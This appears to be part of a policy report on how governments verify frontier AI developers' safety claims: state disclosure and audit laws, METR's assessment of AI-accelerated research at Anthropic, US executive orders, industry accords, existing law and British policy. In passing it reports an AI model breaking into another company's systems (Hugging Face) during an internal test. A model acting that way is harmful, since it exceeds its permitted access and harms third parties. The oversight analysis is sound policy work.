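The starting dates come from DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), New York State's page for its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The Illinois date for safety frameworks is in the Senate-passed version of the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. California gives developers 15 days to report a serious incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours.

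None of these laws lets a state official test a model, demand its weights or stop its release. An attorney general who doubts a system card can sue the developer for a false or misleading statement, but would need evidence, and a statement made reasonably and in good faith is not a violation. An employee might provide that evidence. California and Illinois protect safety staff who report a danger, but New York's act has no whistleblower provisions, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) points out. California therefore verifies companies' claims mostly by reading what they submit and waiting for someone to contradict it. The Carnegie report itself concludes that the state needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem".

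The laws also don't require developers to let outsiders test anything. SB 53 requires each large developer to describe how it "approaches" the use of third parties to assess catastrophic risk. The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the RAISE Act before it took effect, requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the use of third parties. On a plain reading, a company could comply by explaining that it seldom uses outside testers.

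The fines are small for companies of this size. A developer with revenue of $500 million would pay at most $1 million for a first violation, or 0.2% of its revenue, while the EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of turnover. For a company with revenue in the tens of billions, $1 million is negligible. Fines could add up if a state proved many violations. Otherwise the laws rely on developers not wanting a court to find that they misled the public.

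New York's version has two features that California's lacks. It charges large developers for the cost of administering the law, as Illinois does, so the new office doesn't have to depend entirely on the state budget. It also lets that office write further reporting rules without going back to the legislature, which should help it keep up with new kinds of models.

### How an audit would run

On 6 July 2026, Illinois enacted what Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. Cooley (2026), another law firm, thinks it may begin a new phase of regulation in which companies have to demonstrate their risk management as well as describe it. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires very large online platforms to pay for a yearly independent audit.

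Under the Illinois General Assembly's bill, the auditor examines whether the developer has met the law's requirements, which include following its own framework. Had the law applied to GPT-6 Astra, the auditor might have started with OpenAI's decision that its safeguards were sufficient for a model at the "Critical" level. The auditor could have checked whether OpenAI ran the tests its framework describes and whether the right people approved the release, but would not have been required to judge whether the release was wise.

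The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the law. For Astra, that could have included the long internal report that went to OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. The developer may require the auditor to read such documents on site, and may restrict note-taking and copying. The law does not mention access to the model itself. An auditor could argue that it must rerun a test to know whether the published result is true, and a developer could reply that checking compliance requires only the records.

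The auditor must then gather evidence in line with "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for company accounts, but nobody has yet agreed on a set for frontier AI. The first auditors will largely have to settle for themselves questions such as how many test logs to sample and whether they must interview the engineers who disagreed with a release. Two firms could reach different opinions about the same company because one looked harder.

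The auditor signs a report that states whether the developer has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have real authority. The report also lists the people who did the work, their conflicts of interest, their methods and the kinds of information they saw. Readers who cannot see the evidence can at least use these details to judge how hard the auditor tried to find it.

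Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, which it also sends to the state. The developer decides what to redact to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, and must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. The bill does not clearly entitle officials to an unredacted report, though its drafters evidently thought they might obtain one, since it exempts any unredacted report the state holds from freedom-of-information requests.

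At the pace of autumn 2026, when OpenAI replaced Astra in eleven weeks, a developer could release four or five generations of models between annual audits. An audit of the company's procedures stays relevant longer than a test score, because the same committee and framework may govern all of those releases. But auditors would still probably discover a skipped safety test only after the company had replaced the model.

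### Two designs for a market in auditors

Illinois requires audits without saying where enough qualified auditors will come from. Legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had already proposed a way to create them in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). Governments would license private regulators and require AI companies to hire one.

The government would set targets, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. A private regulator would get a licence by showing that its methods could meet them. It would write detailed rules for its clients and monitor whether they followed them. Clients could switch to a competing regulator, which would give regulators a reason to find cheaper and better methods. The government would check the results and withdraw the licence of any regulator whose clients missed the targets. Private regulators could also pay engineers much more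 than a government department can.

Clients that are free to switch regulators might choose the most lenient one, so the design depends on the government's ability to measure outcomes. It can do this for cars, because they crash often enough to produce statistics, but catastrophes caused by AI models are hopefully very rare. If a lax private regulator let its clients run a combined 10% risk of catastrophe each year, it would still have a 59% chance of a clean record after five years (0.9<sup>5</sup>), and the government might well renew its licence. For the worst risks, officials would have to judge the regulator's methods instead of its results, which takes much of the expertise the scheme was meant to let them do without.

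The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, addresses the problem that audits vary widely in depth. One auditor may spend a week reading documents that the company selected, while another spends a year with access to its records and staff. In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much confidence an audit justifies.

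At level 1, auditors examine a particular system for a limited time and take much of what the company tells them on trust. Higher levels require more access to non-public information, more attention to the whole organisation and less reliance on the company's word. Level 4 requires continuous verification that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditors. Brundage and colleagues suggest level 1 as a baseline for frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

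The levels would make it harder for a company to advertise a superficial check as a thorough one. A legislature could also name a level in a statute and raise it as methods improve, whereas Illinois's law uses only the phrase "reasonably necessary". But a level describes the quality of the audit, so a company with a weak framework could still get a very thorough audit confirming that it follows that framework. Hadfield and Clark's scheme deals with that problem, at least in principle, because the government sets the goal.

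### Who pays the auditor and who chooses it

An auditor that depends on a client's fees has a reason to go easy on that client. Credit-rating agencies, the best-known example, once sold their ratings to investors, but around 1970 they began charging the companies whose bonds they rated. By 2006 banks were paying them to rate bundles of mortgages, and a bank that disliked one agency's rating could take its business to another. The US Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) found that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 eventually lost that rating.

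Financial auditors have had similar failures. Arthur Andersen approved the accounts of Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding large debts. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Congress responded with a law that created a public board to inspect auditors, barred them from selling most consulting services to the companies they audit, and made them change the partner in charge every five years. Companies still choose and pay their auditors, and the system works tolerably well, partly because thousands of companies need audits and an auditor can usually afford to lose a client.

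An AI auditor would be in a weaker position than Andersen was with Enron. Andersen gave in to Enron even though Enron's fees were less than 1% of its worldwide revenue. Only a few companies train frontier models, so a specialist auditor might have five clients and lose a fifth of its income if one left.

Illinois bars a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the findings. But the developer still picks the auditor each year and can switch to another. It is also unclear what counts as a "financial interest". Anthropic has chosen the consulting firm Accenture as one of its outside evaluators, and Accenture has a business group, announced in December 2025, that helps companies adopt Anthropic's models. Accenture may do honest work, but it earns money when Anthropic's products sell.

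There are also few experts, and they move between the companies and the bodies that oversee them. Since working on the Carnegie report, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives reports under SB 53, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. These moves spread knowledge, but they also give auditors who may want a job at a developer some reason to soften their criticism.

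The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes that a federal clearinghouse, rather than the developer, choose the auditor. The clearinghouse would accredit auditors against minimum standards, collect fees from the industry and assign an auditor to each job. Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, who wrote the proposal, think government agencies are becoming less able to do neutral technical work because recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened their independence. They would therefore have private firms do the audits and the government oversee those firms.

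An experiment in India supports having independent auditors check what companies disclose. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes work with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, where factories hired and paid their own environmental auditors. Many of these auditors reported pollution just below the legal limit, whatever the true level. For about half of 473 factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

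The repeat measurements were an important part of that reform, and they would be harder to copy in AI audits. An engineer can measure a chimney's emissions again with another instrument, but a second auditor who disagrees that a company "substantially complied" has only offered another judgement. Random assignment also helps less when only three or four auditors are qualified.

The clearinghouse's fee scheme is opt-in, so the developers most in need of an audit could stay out. And if politicians can put pressure on federal agencies, as Garcia and Siegel Singh fear, they can also put pressure on a federal clearinghouse. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a similar body, a board that would assign rating agencies to new securities. The final law passed the idea to the Securities and Exchange Commission for study, and the commission never set up the board.

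### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic let the evaluation group METR examine how much AI was speeding up the company's research. If AI does much of the work of building its successors, new models may arrive faster than anyone can test them. Only the company has the data needed to measure the speedup, so the case is a good test of what an outsider with unusual access can establish.

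Between 12 August and 29 October, METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff working at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but it used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team saw benchmark results for released and unreleased models, figures on computing power and staffing, and surveys of employees. The team also interviewed about 15 people. It did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or to the unreleased models. Anthropic had signed a White House accord promising to work with outside auditors or evaluators, and it described the arrangement as "employee-like access" in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026).

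METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main evidence was Anthropic's score on an index that combines many benchmarks, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, and it was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it.

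The estimate depends heavily on the method used. Other reasonable analyses of the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. Results on tasks with clear right answers may also be a poor guide to messier work. News reports such as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) led with the factor of two, although METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

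Readers can't fully judge the estimate because Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. METR kept the right to disclose that information had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers go faster. That is a plausible safety reason and also a commercial one, and an outsider cannot separate the two. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and added that much of the hidden material could be interpreted in more than one way.

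METR's access was most useful for comparing Anthropic's public and private accounts. In August, Anthropic stated in its public risk report that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where it said the overall speedup had plausibly passed that factor. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Though not plainly false, the public statement was more reassuring than the evidence supported, and nobody outside the company could have known that from the published report.

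METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Anthropic attributed this to its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than to what it had observed in current models, so it is unclear whether METR's review influenced the decision.

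METR appears willing to criticize Anthropic. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a small and poorly framed survey of staff. Anthropic then gave METR more access. Even so, Anthropic chose the evaluator, agreed to the visit and decided what the public could read. A company with something to hide could have refused at any of those points. Illinois's law will stop developers from refusing an audit, but they will still choose the auditor and make the first decision about redactions.

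This kind of checking also takes a lot of labour. The assessment took two and a half people eleven weeks, equivalent to more than half a year of one expert's work, and covered one question at one company. An Illinois audit will have to cover every topic in a developer's framework.

### Federal bills and the future of the state laws

Members of Congress have proposed requiring audits nationally, and some of their proposals would displace the state laws. The draft Great American AI Act, which Obernolte and a Democrat, Lori Trahan, published in June 2026, would require large developers to publish safety frameworks much like California's. Developers would face penalties of up to $1 million per day for breaking the act's safety requirements. The draft would also bar states for three years from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, though states could still regulate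 how people use them, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

Trahan's office said that the bill would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, including their auditing standards, and that state attorneys general could enforce the federal version. Brad Carson, who leads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the bill would turn "the current floor" of state law into a federal ceiling. Developers would have one set of rules instead of several, but only state legislatures have so far passed frontier safety laws in the United States, and a freeze on state legislation would stop them from correcting mistakes in their own laws or the federal one.

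The same two members introduced the narrower FRONTIER Act in July, which would require the very largest developers to hire "independent verification organizations", private auditors that continually assess a company's governance, monitoring and safeguards. A Commerce Department under secretary would license the auditors and write minimum requirements for safety frameworks (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). The bill is stricter than Illinois's law, under which no public body approves the auditor in advance, and it resembles Hadfield and Clark's scheme. The government could take away the licence of an auditor that approved everything. The November revision of Obernolte's plan would go further, because it includes a power to order corrections.

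Anthropic circulated its own draft bill privately in Congress until Politico published it in October. Evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by persuading a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. A court hearing would protect developers from arbitrary decisions. But the government would have to prove its case with evidence that the developer mostly holds, and without licensed auditors it would have fewer trustworthy people to interpret that evidence. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that the wording of this provision was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

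The version of SB 315 that the Illinois Senate passed lets a developer comply by following a federal law instead, but only if that law requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's. Congress could override that condition. A three-year freeze like the one in the June draft, if passed in 2027, would last into 2030. The first compulsory audits in the United States, due in 2028, would then take place only if the federal law also required them.

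## The case for voluntary testing and few new rules

Supporters of voluntary testing want governments to test models by agreement with developers, and to deal with harm mainly through existing laws. They oppose making testing a legal condition of release. The US and UK governments both hold roughly this view, and both run testing programmes. Supporters argue that rules written now would fix the wrong tests in law, and that courts and agencies can already punish most of the harm a model might do. They also expect developers to share their models more readily with a government that acts as a partner than with one that acts as an inspector, and they fear that a country which regulates alone will fall behind or lose access to the best models.

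There is good evidence that technical rules go out of date. In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order that made developers report any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Fifteen months later DeepSeek released R1, which rivalled OpenAI's best reasoning model of the time on many benchmarks. DeepSeek built R1 on a model that uses 37 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) at a time, and trained that model on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so the main run needed roughly 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup>, operations. That is about a thirtieth of Biden's threshold and a third of the EU's. De Mooy (2026) adds in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer About Its Secretive Frontier AI Framework* that developers can change what a model can do after the main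 run, with little extra computing power.

Tests named in a law also go out of date quickly. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, so a law that required developers to report that score could no longer help a regulator decide which of two new models is better at hacking.

This is a strong argument against writing numbers and benchmarks into statutes, but not against giving an agency the power to test. The EU's AI Act requires up-to-date methods without naming them, and the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the computing threshold.

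Cooperation has the better record on access so far. Anthropic agreed to let the British and American testing institutes examine an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release in October 2024. The EU's AI Office gained its power to demand access almost two years later and has not yet publicly used it to test a model. But cooperation has limits, as the AI Office found with the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered about this summer's hacking incidents.

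### What Executive Order 14409 asks of developers

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on 2 June 2026, twelve days after the White House dropped an earlier draft. The order is the main US text on voluntary testing. It begins with a refusal to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". Much of it concerns defending government computers, and Section 3 covers model testing.

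That section gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The same agencies had to design a framework that lets a developer ask whether a model still in development meets that standard. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the government and the developer choose together. Operators of critical infrastructure are meant to get the model early and use it to find flaws in their own systems. Elsewhere the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators that should get such help.

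The 30 days therefore end when the trusted partners get the model, which may be well before the public does. A developer that releases in stages, as OpenAI did with Astra, could give the government its 30 days without delaying the public launch by a month.

The order also avoids the weakness of computing thresholds, because it classifies a model by what it can do. But it covers only hacking ability, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside it unless the model was also very good at hacking.

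Under Section 3(c), none of this can be read as authorizing a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The president could hardly have created one alone, since, as De Mooy points out, an executive order can impose new duties on companies only where Congress has already passed a law that allows it. The order promises developers confidentiality and protection for their intellectual property, but it creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company whose model leaked from a government computer would have to sue under some other law.

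The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the scheme could miss a dangerous model if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short. Companies that want government contracts and goodwill will probably take part. A new company with neither is less likely to, and a Chinese developer is very unlikely to hand an unreleased model to the NSA. The report also warns that a government store of sensitive details about frontier models would attract spies. The compulsory scheme in Warner's bill has the same problem.

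A White House official said the agencies finished the framework by their August deadline, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. The framework provides for voluntary tests of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks. Little else is public, because the White House decided to keep the framework secret. Outsiders do not know what score makes a model "covered" or what the government does when it is concerned about a model.

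The NSA has some reason to keep its benchmark secret. If it published the benchmark, developers could train their models to do well or badly on it, and attackers would learn which abilities the agency fears most. De Mooy accepts that the tests may need to stay classified, but argues that the threshold need not. For decades the US government has published the key lengths that determine which encryption needs export review, while keeping its assessment methods secret. A similar published threshold for AI would let a developer predict, before it finished training a model, whether the government would want to see it.

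OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a two-week restricted rollout in the summer, while officials were still designing the framework. De Mooy argues that this episode did not settle when the review period starts, what justifies extending it, or what happens when it ends. She proposes that developers should be free to release a model when the period ends, unless the government names a legal power to stop them. She also reports that about 100 organisations had early access to models, with no published rule for who got it. Early access allows a bank to repair its systems sooner than other banks can.

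The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. It proposes that research centres such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory check the assessments, while the agencies keep the final decision, and that the National Institute of Standards and Technology publish criteria for trusted partners. These centres already have secure buildings and qualified staff, and they are financially independent of developers. However, they rely on funding from the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. They could probably catch technical errors, but may be less willing to challenge a decision that their main customer wants.

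### The order to suspend Anthropic's models

The Trump administration forced Anthropic to take frontier models offline within two weeks of signing an order that disclaimed any licensing power. The Congressional Research Service writes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities. De Mooy writes that an export control order shut down Anthropic's frontier models for nineteen days.

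US export law lets the Commerce Department require a company to get a licence before sending sensitive technology abroad or sharing it with foreigners inside the country. Congress wrote the law to keep such technology away from rival states, and exempted decisions made under it from most of the usual requirements for public notice, hearings and court review. Export controls are an odd tool for judging whether a model is safe, but the government can impose them quickly, and they are easy to apply to an online service with customers in many countries.

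The episode helps the case for few new rules because the government stopped a model it considered dangerous without any testing law. But it also damages that case, because businesses that relied on Anthropic's models lost them without warning, and the government had published neither its criteria nor a way for Anthropic to get the models reinstated. The EU's AI Act looks restrained by comparison, since it sets out when the Commission can use its powers. A country without a testing law may still compel AI companies to act, and may do so less predictably.

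It is also hard to call the August framework fully voluntary, because a developer deciding whether to give the NSA 30 days with its next model knows that the same government can switch off its current ones. De Mooy suspects that companies have gone along with the reviews because resisting would be worse for them than complying. If so, the government may get wide participation, which would ease the worry that developers will decline. But that participation would come from pressure that no statute limits, which is not what most supporters of light regulation have in mind.

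### The Joint Commitment of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities at the White House. The six leaders were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, and Elon Musk, whose AI company xAI is now part of SpaceX.

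The companies promised to put "robust internal controls" in place and monitor internally whether they work. They also promised to hire an "independent external auditor" to assess the controls and to set up a board committee to read the internal and external auditors' reports. CP24's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) and the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety Accord* (2026) both describe these steps. According to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, the controls should track each model's capabilities and alignment (how far it does what its developer intends) and keep models from hacking into other systems.

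Public companies already check their finances in this way. Managers run the controls, internal auditors test them, an outside firm tests them again, and a board committee hears from both. This makes it harder for senior people to claim later that nobody told them. Unlike in financial auditing, no public body inspects the auditors under the accord, and no regulator receives their reports. The auditor also examines only the company's controls, so the accord alone does not ensure that anyone outside the company tests a model.

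The accord also sets no penalty for breaking it. Trump called it "morally binding". He said the companies would be "policing each other", as reported by Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*. Rivals have a motive to expose each other's failures, but they cannot see each other's records. Trump also said about ten people would join a committee to watch over the arrangement, and that within days he would name someone to oversee it.

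Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the accord as a path towards self-regulation but thought it left other questions about frontier AI unanswered. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told the Associated Press that he was sceptical of "so much faith in self-policing", given the recent hacking incidents. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that nobody audits the auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells accredited AI assessments and would gain if the accord required accreditation, but a company could indeed satisfy the text with an auditor that has never examined an AI model.

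The most detailed outside scrutiny of a signatory since then is METR's assessment of Anthropic. The accord deserves only limited credit for it, because METR began that work seven weeks before the signing. The accord says it "may make sense to codify these steps" in law later, and Zuckerberg described the accord as a start.

### How far existing law reaches

Supporters of few new rules can accept a weak accord if ordinary law deals with the harm, and it does deal with some of it. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about refunds, and rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) took action against Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. According to the FTC, the true figure for general text was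 53%. The FTC needed no AI law, because the Federal Trade Commission Act bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. The case was close to what a safety regulator would call verification, since a public body compared a company's claim about its model with test results and found the claim false.

The FTC is now using the same power on frontier developers. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, in an inquiry that began in the summer. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding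 AI safety probe*, 2026). Anthropic said the inquiry could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models.

A US agency can already compel frontier developers to produce internal records, much as the AI Office can under Article 91. The FTC could compare a company's public statements about a model with its staff's messages to each other, which no California state official can easily do. The threat of design changes also suggests that Anthropic takes the inquiry seriously.

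But consumer protection law is a poor fit for catastrophic risk. To prove deception, the FTC has to find a misleading claim that matters to consumers, so a company that says little about safety faces little risk of a deception case. To prove unfairness, it has to show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits. It is unclear whether a break-in at another company during an internal test, such as the one at Hugging Face, counts as an injury to consumers. The FTC also approached these companies after the incidents, and it has no standing programme for testing models before release.

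The FTC's penalties are also slow, because it usually cannot fine a company the first time the company deceives people. The FTC has to obtain an order first and can then seek fines if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 over broken privacy promises, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order. That is far more than any state's frontier AI law allows for a single violation, but it came seven years after the order, which is a very long time in AI.

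The FTC could help enforce the Joint Commitment. If a company publicly promises an independent audit and never hires an auditor, the commission could treat the promise as deceptive. A promise of "robust internal controls" would be harder to enforce, because almost any company can argue that its controls are robust. Politics may also affect enforcement. Duball notes that when Trump listed the agencies that would catch people misusing AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the FTC.

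Criminal law has a different gap. Executive Order 14409 directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers. The federal hacking statute punishes people who gain access knowingly or intentionally, so it covers a criminal who uses an AI agent to break into a bank's computers. It fits the Hugging Face break-in badly, because no OpenAI employee seems to have intended it. Lawyers have filed a class action against OpenAI under a California computer crime law, and argue that the models' autonomy is no defence. A court may agree, which would give developers a strong reason to secure their tests. Until a court rules, nobody knows how much of the law covers a model that acts on its own. Anthropic told potential investors that it might face "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and that it was unclear which laws would apply.

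That warning appeared in a prospectus, and securities law is one of the more useful existing tools. When a company sells shares to the public in the United States, investors can sue it for a materially false statement in its registration documents without proving that it meant to deceive them. Anthropic used an amended registration filing in November to announce that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress. But securities law protects investors, and a danger that would fall mainly on other people may not affect the share price much. Private companies can also avoid most of these duties.

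Together these laws can punish false claims and compensate some victims. They work best when a developer has made a specific public statement, and the disclosure laws in California and New York require such statements. Existing law is therefore a better argument against a new licensing agency than against disclosure rules.

### Why Britain refuses compulsory testing

Britain's government makes a different case because it has to consider models built in other countries. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, told the BBC on 6 December 2026 that independent testing before release should not become a legal duty. Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*, reports that he worried Britain might take a legal step and find it had "lost access to the frontier models". Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, reports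 him saying that it was "not as easy" as passing a law and watching the risks go away. He also saw little point in rules that had nobody to regulate. Constantin, citing the *Guardian*, adds that officials fear, more specifically, that AISI could lose its early access to American models if Britain creates a new regulator.

Reynolds said that no single country could pass such a law. This is true of a law to slow AI development worldwide, but China already requires companies to pass a security assessment before they launch a public chatbot. His point about access is stronger. In 2024 Meta withheld a new model from the EU, citing an unpredictable regulatory environment, and OpenAI's video generator Sora reached Europe nearly three months after its American launch. But Sora reached Britain just as late, and Britain had no AI law. These cases suggest that a country that regulates alone should expect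 some products to arrive late. They do not show that developers would abandon a large market over a test, and OpenAI and Anthropic still sell their models in the EU four months after the AI Office gained its powers.

AISI's early access is more fragile than ordinary sales, because developers grant it voluntarily and earn nothing from it directly. If inspectors could fine a company for what AISI found, the company might well show AISI less. Parliament could reduce that risk by keeping AISI separate from any new regulator or by making access compulsory. Britain has less leverage over developers than the EU, but a British law could accept the evidence they already send to the EU, which would make compliance cheaper and withdrawal from the British market harder to justify.

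Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, maintains that Parliament can set the terms for AI sold in Britain. The committee's report, *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any legal power to demand access to a model, independently verify a developer's safety claims, or stop a release. The committee praises AISI's work but points out that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor disclosure of incidents. Neither voluntary cooperation nor British law settles what happens when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. The committee concedes, however, that most of the leading developers are outside Britain's jurisdiction.

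The government's alternative at home is to leave AI to the regulators of each sector, as EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026) reports. A medicines regulator knows more about a diagnostic tool than a general AI agency would. But this approach showed its weakness in January 2026, when users of the social network X were making sexualised images of real people with xAI's chatbot Grok. Ofcom, the communications regulator, opened an investigation into X under the Online Safety Act, but said it could not investigate the making of such images on Grok's standalone service because of how the act treats chatbots. General-purpose models tend not to belong to a single sector, and no British sector regulator is responsible for checking whether such a model can hack into a hardened browser.

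Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, has argued that testing is not enough and that countries must build up their defences (Stan, 2026, *Kanishka Narayan says countries must harden their defences against AI*). This is one of the better arguments for the government's position, because a hospital that repairs its software is safer from every model, including stolen models and those whose developers never agreed to testing. Defence works less well against harms that no software update can prevent, such as a new pathogen, and defenders still need testers to tell them what the next model can do.

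Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants international principles first. On 30 November he told a committee of senior MPs that nations must agree that humans will always keep control of AI systems. AISI had just warned him in a letter that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development (transcript in Byrne, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, 2026). Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out the principle of human control behind the compact.

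An agreement that included both the United States and China would resolve Reynolds's objection, because developers would have nowhere more lenient to go. But the G20 works by consensus, its declarations are not legally binding, and the American government, one of its members, has just chosen self-policing over new legislation. Even if the talks succeed in 2027, each country will have to decide how to carry out the independent checks, and Britain will face the question about legal powers that it is putting off now.

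A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill in September. Burnham indicated that the international principles should come first, Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). On 5 December Blaise Metreweli, the head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, said developers should give independent researchers access to advanced models before they go on sale, and compared this with safety checks on aircraft and medicines. She included open-weight models, whose release a developer cannot reverse. The next day, Reynolds rejected making such access a legal duty.

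The government has not permanently ruled out a law. In September Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), Burnham has also left open the option of introducing domestic protections before the international talks conclude.

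## Whether governments have the staff, money and time to test

Reynolds wants to protect AISI's access to American models, and the EU has given its AI Office the power to demand access. In both cases, a small number of public employees then have to do the testing.

| | AI Office (EU) | CAISSI (US) | AISI (UK) | California's offices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | More than 140, with about 40 on the safety of general-purpose models | Very small | More than 100 technical staff | No testing staff under SB 53 |
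| Money | €46.5 million in early funding | $10 million a year | £60 million a year until 2029/30 | No testing budget under SB 53 |
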